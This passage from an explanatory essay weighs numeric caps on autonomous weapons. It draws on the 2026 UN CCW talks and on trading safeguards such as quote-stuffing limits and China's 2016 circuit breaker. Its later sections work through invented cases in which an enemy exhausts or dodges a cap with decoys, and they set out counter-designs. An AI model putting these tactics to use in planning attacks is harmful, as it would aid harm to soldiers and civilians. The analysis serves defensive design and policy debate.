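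The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the report, and listed several losses, including references to ethics, predictability and the design of weapons. The list didn't mention the number of engagements, but the chair's earlier wording had already left that out, so its absence from the list is inconclusive. The December draft shows that a count was once acceptable to the group, at least provisionally, but not that every government accepted one in the end.

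Even if the words survived, they would be a weak cap. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no particular thresholds, so a state could set its limit at 10,000 engagements and still claim to have one. The December draft also had no provision for verification. It only encouraged states to share how they review the legality of new weapons, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said hours before the report was adopted that it created no new legal obligations and shouldn't become a step towards a binding agreement. She added that nothing in it required states to share source code or training data. Without access to the code, inspectors would have to rely on hardware and observed behaviour.

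### The November 2026 conference

The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The ICRC wanted the conference to start negotiations on a binding agreement in 2027. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it supported that summer's draft as a baseline but asked for two additions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one an hour later, and a weapon might not detect the change. Like a pre-trade check, these additions would restrict each action instead of the total.

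Russia saw no need for new restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and states should decide for themselves how to control them. Brokers also choose their own limits, but they must have some, and the SEC can punish unreasonable ones. Russia's position would not require states to set limits or give a regulator the power to punish unreasonable ones.

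In September, the United States praised the revised draft as a sufficient basis for further work and said its main concern was whether the text stated the law accurately, but in November it opposed binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Russia and Israel also opposed them, while around 100 countries supported them.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, but the conference ended on the morning of 21 November without agreeing to this. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that countries instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether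 the result should be binding, the Turkish outlet Anews reports. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A country at war can evidently still be willing to discuss common limits, although Ukraine would presumably want them to bind Russia too.

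The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. If the SEC had needed the consent of every broker in 2010, including those selling unfiltered access, the market access rule might never have passed.

Willing countries could write a treaty in another forum, as many did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. They might have plenty of support, since the ICRC counted 163 states behind a UN General Assembly committee's October call for negotiations. Such a treaty could include a count of engagements and even inspections, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Nasdaq's rule had the same weakness in January 2010, because traders who didn't want the checks could send their orders to another exchange.

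## An opponent who can exploit the limit

A military that caps its weapons has to expect the enemy to study the cap and look for ways to exploit it. Traders also study exchange limits, but regulators can punish them for some ways of exploiting those limits.

### Flooding an exchange with orders

Quote stuffing means placing a large number of orders and cancelling them quickly. This can slow down systems that other traders rely on, or make it look as if something has happened to the stock.

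Gao and Mizrach (2017), in *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality*, searched Nasdaq's messages from 2008 to 2016 for such floods. They looked for minutes with at least 500 very fast cancellations in one security, if that number was also 30 standard deviations above the recent average for that minute of the day. They excluded any stock that had been in the news within a day before or after. They still found an average of 917 episodes a day in 2011, spread over 273 securities. *Quote Stuffing* (2016) reports that more than 74% of securities listed on American exchanges had at least one episode in 2010.

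The floods made trading more expensive for other investors. In the minute after a flood, the median gap between the best buying and selling prices on Nasdaq rose from 0.2% to 0.234%, and prices became more volatile there and on other exchanges. The floods also delayed the shared feed that combines prices from all the exchanges. In 2015 and 2016, about 80,000 extra messages across Nasdaq delayed that feed by a thousandth of a second, but just 268 fast cancellations in one stock were enough to delay that stock's prices by as much. A fast firm that gets its prices directly from the exchanges could use the delay to trade with people who still see old prices.

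A dealer may cancel orders rapidly to control its own risk, so not every burst of cancellations is an attack. Gao and Mizrach measured these bursts but didn't establish the reasons for them. They found that fast traders' share of aggressive trading rose during the bursts, which fits a profit motive but doesn't prove one.

Throttles give some protection because they count messages by sender, so a firm that floods an exchange uses up its own allowance, not a competitor's. The shared systems are still exposed, since 268 messages would stay within a limit of 500 a second, which CME Group uses for new orders on its futures platform.

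A cap on a weapon lacks even that protection, because the defender's launches count toward it and an enemy can cause launches by giving the defender something to shoot at.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

Circuit breakers are similarly vulnerable because they respond to prices, which any large trader can move. In China, traders triggered one twice in a week, and most were probably just trying to protect themselves.

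After violent price swings in 2015, China's securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker for the whole stock market at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index reached the 5% threshold at 13:12, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). Trading was due to resume at 13:27, and seven minutes after it resumed the index was down 7%. On Thursday 7 January, the index had lost 5% by 9:42, twelve minutes after the market opened, as SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 9:59 the market had closed for the day after about 14 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

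The regulator said the system had a "magnet effect", in which investors sell faster as the index nears a threshold, bringing the halt closer. Once the index had fallen 5%, investors knew that a further drop of two percentage points would halt trading until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a reason to sell at once. Analysts and investors quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) thought the thresholds were too low and too close together; the American equivalents are 7%, 13% and 20%.

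The regulator also said that the breaker was not the main cause of the slump, which is plausible. The yuan had just fallen to a five-year low, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But those worries don't explain why the fall sped up on 7 January, when the first five percentage points took twelve minutes and the last two points took two minutes.

The United States had a similar but milder experience on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index halted trading at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. After trading resumed, prices fell so fast that the index reached the next threshold, a 550-point fall, by 3:30, and the market closed early. Later rules defined the thresholds as percentages and set them further apart.

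### Why a halt can attract the price

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the magnet effect with a model in which nobody panics or manipulates anything. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) works through it with two investors who trade one stock. The optimist borrows to buy more of the stock. While the market is open, he can sell some if the price falls. During a halt he can't, and a further fall could leave him unable to repay his debt, so he has to be out of debt by the moment the halt begins.

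When the more optimistic investor sells at the threshold, the buyer is the pessimist, who thinks the stock is worth less. The price must then fall to what the pessimist will pay, even if he has only a tenth of the money in the market. Both investors know this in advance, so the price starts to fall before the threshold, and bad news moves it more than it otherwise would.

The draft assumes a 5% threshold and a stock whose underlying value typically moves by 3% a day. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold reaches 6%, nearly twice what it would be without a breaker. Three quarters of the way through, it reaches only 4.5%, because a halt then would trap the investors for less time. The breaker makes the largest daily price swings rarer but fairly large ones more common.

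The evidence from real markets is mixed. Chen and his co-authors tested the model on E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020, as Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the American market came closer to a halt, trading volume rose and volatility rose at an accelerating rate. This fits the model, but a market that has already lost 5% is usually in trouble for other reasons, and their effects are hard to separate from the breaker's.

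*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus among earlier studies of limits on price movements. One had found a magnet effect in Korean stocks, and another that US Treasury bond futures prices tended to turn back as they neared the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports calmer trading near the daily limits on individual stocks in China, where the breaker failed. Such a limit can let people keep trading within the permitted range, so it gives them less reason to rush than a complete halt does. Theoretical support for breakers is also stronger when some traders know more than others, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, presumably because a pause gives the rest time to catch up.

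A military's own limit could produce a magnet effect among its units without any enemy action. Suppose ten drone crews share an allowance of 20 engagements and have used 16. Each crew knows that the others may take the last four, so it has a reason to attack a doubtful target now instead of waiting for better evidence. Giving each crew its own allowance would stop the crews competing for engagements, but a crew whose allowance expires at midnight may still rush to use it just before then.

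The draft by Chen and colleagues also warns that anyone who sets a threshold using price records from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trip, because the breaker changes how people trade. Officers who chose a cap from the records of past exercises would make the same mistake, since nobody in those exercises was trying to use up the cap.

### What restrains traders

A trader who floods an exchange or fakes demand risks being identified and fined. Under British law, orders that disrupt a trading system or overload its order book can count as market manipulation. Regulators have also pursued spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders he doesn't intend to carry out. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) mentions two examples. The authorities accused the trader Navinder Singh Sarao of making the 2010 Flash Crash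 worse by spoofing, and the high-speed trading company Tower Research Capital agreed in 2019 to pay about $60 million over spoofing allegations.

These cases depend on records. American regulators can trace orders for shares and options through a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, but it is expensive. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) made changes to reduce its cost. One of them, reported in Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026), was to delete older data, so manipulation discovered after several years may now be harder to prove. The SEC has since asked for comments on whether to change its audit trails further, citing privacy and cybersecurity as well as cost.

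Even with good records, regulators have to show what the trader intended. *Market Manipulation as a Security Problem* (2019) notes that it is hard to tell malice from irrational behaviour. Some exchanges have therefore added a "speed bump", which delays every message slightly. The delay at IEX, an American exchange, is 350 millionths of a second, which is enough to spoil some tricks that depend on being first.

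It isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to enforcement. Gao and Mizrach found that quote stuffing in 2013–2016 fell to 30% of its 2008 level, but they link the drop to a general decline in high-speed trading, not to fines.

An enemy in wartime faces none of these restraints. The law of war allows decoys, false radio messages and mock attacks. It forbids faking protected status, for instance by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck, but it does not forbid sending empty drones to use up a battery's allowance. The designer of a military cap therefore has to work out in advance how an enemy would exploit it. Four methods seem most likely, and the examples below are all invented.

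### Using up the allowance with decoys

An enemy can send cheap targets until the defender reaches its cap, and then send the real attack. Suppose a battery holds 40 interceptors and may fire 16 an hour before an officer has to approve more. The enemy sends 16 unarmed drones, the battery fires one interceptor at each, and 8 missiles follow within the hour. Unless an officer approves more launches before the missiles arrive, the battery can't fire any of its remaining 24 interceptors.

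Decoys can empty a battery that has no cap, but the enemy would need 40 of them. The cap has reduced the number to 16. If the software recognises some decoys and ignores them, the enemy needs more:

Decoys needed = cap / (1 − share of decoys ignored)

Software that ignored three decoys in four would raise the number of decoys needed to exhaust the cap from 16 to 64. A cap that refills over time has the same weakness. In the earlier bound on mistaken launches, N ≤ B + rT, decoys use up the burst B, leaving the battery with only the slow refill r.

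The best reply is to give different kinds of target separate budgets. The battery could keep 10 of its 16 launches for anything moving as fast as a missile and use only 6 on slow drones. Empty drones could use up only those 6. To use up the other 10, the enemy would have to build decoys that fly like missiles, which cost much more. The budget for slow targets can be tight because they leave time for a person to act. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, which is enough time for an officer at the console to release more launches.

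Separate budgets depend on sorting targets correctly, and the Patriot battery that shot down a Navy F/A-18 in 2003 would have counted that launch against the wrong budget. But the error would have used one launch from a budget of 10, so the budget would still have limited the total number of mistakes.

### Provoking a stop

A safety rule that stops a weapon when something looks wrong gives the enemy a reason to make something look wrong. Suppose 12 drones are hunting tanks, and their software suspends all of them after three strikes on objects that turn out not to be vehicles, because a sensor might be faulty. The enemy puts out inflatable tanks. After the drones strike three of these, all 12 fly home, and the enemy moves its real tanks.

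The rule worked as its designers intended, because the drones were attacking the wrong things. Raising the trigger from three bad strikes to ten would make the trick harder, but it would also let a faulty group make seven more.

A better reply is a partial stop. After the third bad strike, the drones could stay in the air while an officer approved each attack. The enemy could then delay attacks but not ground the drones. The officer could also look at the pictures, see that the tanks were inflatable, and restore the drones' authority to attack on their own in areas without decoys.

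This creates a different risk, because officers who have seen several enemy tricks may start to explain every alarm that way. If a sensor fails, they might blame the bad strikes on decoys and switch the drones back on. The rule for restoring authority should therefore require positive evidence of a trick, such as a photograph of the deflated tank.

### Staying just below the limit

An enemy who knows where the limit is can also avoid reaching it. Suppose an air base's defences may fire 10 interceptors an hour before an officer has to review the situation. The enemy sends 9 cheap drones an hour all night. The base never reaches the cap, and after eight hours it has fired 72 interceptors at targets that may not have been worth shooting at. The officers on duty would notice the firing, but no rule would have required any of them to decide whether to continue.

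The large sale before the Flash Crash likewise stayed under the limits on single orders. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article concedes that an aggressor could avoid a battlefield circuit breaker in the same way.

A second limit over a longer period helps. If the base also requires a review after 30 launches in a night, the enemy's drones will trigger one in the fourth hour. An enemy who knows both limits could still spread 30 drones over the night, but that is less than half of 72.

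An undisclosed threshold helps more. Each hour, the software could pick a number from 4 to 10 at random and call for a review once launches exceed it. Nine drones would then trigger a review in five hours out of seven, on average, and an enemy who wanted to be sure of avoiding one could send no more than 4. The base could keep firing up to its normal limit of 10 during the review, so a review that comes too early would take only a few minutes of an officer's time. A random threshold for stopping the weapons would be much riskier, because it might be 4 during a real attack.

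### Attacking during the pause

A military cap that stops one side's weapons leaves the enemy free to move, whereas a trading halt stops all buyers and sellers on an exchange together, so nobody can profit there from others being unable to trade.

Suppose a launcher at a border post locks after four launches until an officer has reviewed them, which usually takes 10 minutes. The enemy sends four decoys, watches the fourth launch, and then sends in helicopters. They arrive three minutes after that launch and leave five minutes later, before the review would usually be finished.

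The post could have three launchers that take turns, so that a second takes over while the officer reviews the first. The enemy would then need 12 decoys within the 10 minutes instead of 4, but a software fault shared by all three launchers could also cause 12 mistaken launches instead of 4.

Human release is a better reply, because the cap doesn't stop a crew from approving launches themselves. They could fire at the helicopters one launch at a time while the review is under way. But the crew must be awake, trained and at the console, and a government that bought an autonomous launcher to save on crews may not have provided one.

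### Publishing the limit or keeping it secret

Exchanges publish most of their limits. Firms need the numbers to write programs that stay within them, and a firm that abuses this knowledge can still be fined. Even so, openness has drawbacks. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied halts in E-Mini futures that began immediately after economic news, and found that prices around these halts mostly overshot the level the news justified. They conclude that regulators have to weigh the appeal of simple, transparent rules against such distortions and the bad incentives that come with them.

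The consequences are much more serious for an army. If it announces that its drones may attack no more than 4 trucks an hour without new approval, the enemy can send 40 trucks down the road together and expect to lose 4. If it keeps the limit secret, a neighbouring country that sees 300 armed drones has to plan as though they had no limit, and the two countries can't agree on reciprocal caps.

A cap may not stay secret for long. An enemy can get a good estimate of it in an afternoon by sending decoys and counting the launches before the weapon pauses. Changing the cap daily would make the estimate outdated, but the officers who have to plan around the cap would need to be told each new number.

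One compromise is to publish a ceiling and keep the current limit secret. A government could announce that no group of its drones will make more than 12 attacks in an hour without new approval, while secretly setting the limit at 4 on most days. Other countries would learn the worst case if they believed the announcement, though they would have little means of checking it. An enemy trying to use up the allowance with decoys wouldn't know whether it needed 4 or 12, and would have to send 12 to be sure.

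That seems reasonable for weapons that attack, but less so for missile defences. A neighbour has little to fear from an interceptor, while an enemy could gain a lot from knowing when the interceptors will stop firing. A government could therefore keep both the ceiling and the setting of its defences secret without alarming many people.

It could also show the real numbers in confidence to legislators, auditors and allies. This would do little for a rival, but somebody outside the army could then object if the cap was absurdly high.

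The government could also publish a cryptographic hash of a document containing its current caps and a long random number to keep others from guessing the caps. After a crisis, it could release the document, and anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that the text had not changed. This would show what the written limits had been, but not whether the weapons had stayed within them.

### When it pays to cap alone

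All of these exploits cost the side with the cap something, and the enemy need not have a cap at all. A simple test is whether the harm that the cap is expected to prevent is greater than the harm it is expected to allow. Capping alone pays when:

p × L > q × C

Here p is the chance, over a year for instance, that one's own weapons run out of control in a way the cap would contain, and L is the harm the cap would then prevent. L doesn't include harm from mistakes made before a weapon reaches its cap, because the cap doesn't prevent those. The chance of an attack that the cap would keep one from answering is q, and C is the harm from such an attack.

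In an invented example, p is 1%, L is 100 and C is 10, with L and C in whatever unit of harm the government prefers. The left side is 1. The cap is worth having if q is 5%, which makes the right side 0.5, but not if q is 20%, which makes it 2. The two sides are equal when q is 10%. The table adds two variations, also with invented numbers.

| Case | p × L | q × C | Does the cap pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
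| q is 5% | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| q is 20% | 1 | 2 | No |
| q is 20%, but separate budgets cut C from 10 to 3 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| q is 5%, but the army counts only 40 of the 100 units of harm | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |

As the third row shows, a cap that would be reckless in its crude form can be worth having once the defender counters the exploits with separate budgets and an officer who can authorize more launches.

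The last row is about whose harm counts. If 60 of the 100 units would fall on foreign civilians or other countries, an army that considers only its own losses will reject a cap that is worth adopting when everyone's losses are counted. This is a reason for someone other than the army to do the calculation.

Nobody can estimate most of these terms well. Militaries have seldom used fully automatic modes in combat, so there are few failures to calculate p from, and the software changes faster than the evidence builds up. L may be even harder to estimate, because the same mistaken strike could lead to an apology or a war.

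Estimating q means predicting the enemy's decisions, and governments have a poor record at that. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez about VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system meant to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by the information they sent in, so they sent in a lot, much of it bogus.

The cap also changes q. The chance of an attack may rise from 5% to 20% once the enemy learns that the defences stop after 16 launches. By the figures above, the cap would be worth having only while it stayed secret.

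C is probably the easiest term to estimate. An army can run the same exercise with and without the cap and compare the losses, as long as the officers playing the enemy know about the cap and try to exploit it.

With so much uncertainty, the test can't show by itself whether the cap is worthwhile. If p could be anything from 0.1% to 5%, the left side runs from 0.1 to 5, and the cap might or might not be worthwhile at either value of q. The test is more useful when worked backwards from the value of q at which the cap stops being worthwhile, which is 10%. Officers who can't estimate q may still be able to judge whether it is above or below 10%, and those who want to reject the cap would have to argue that it is above.
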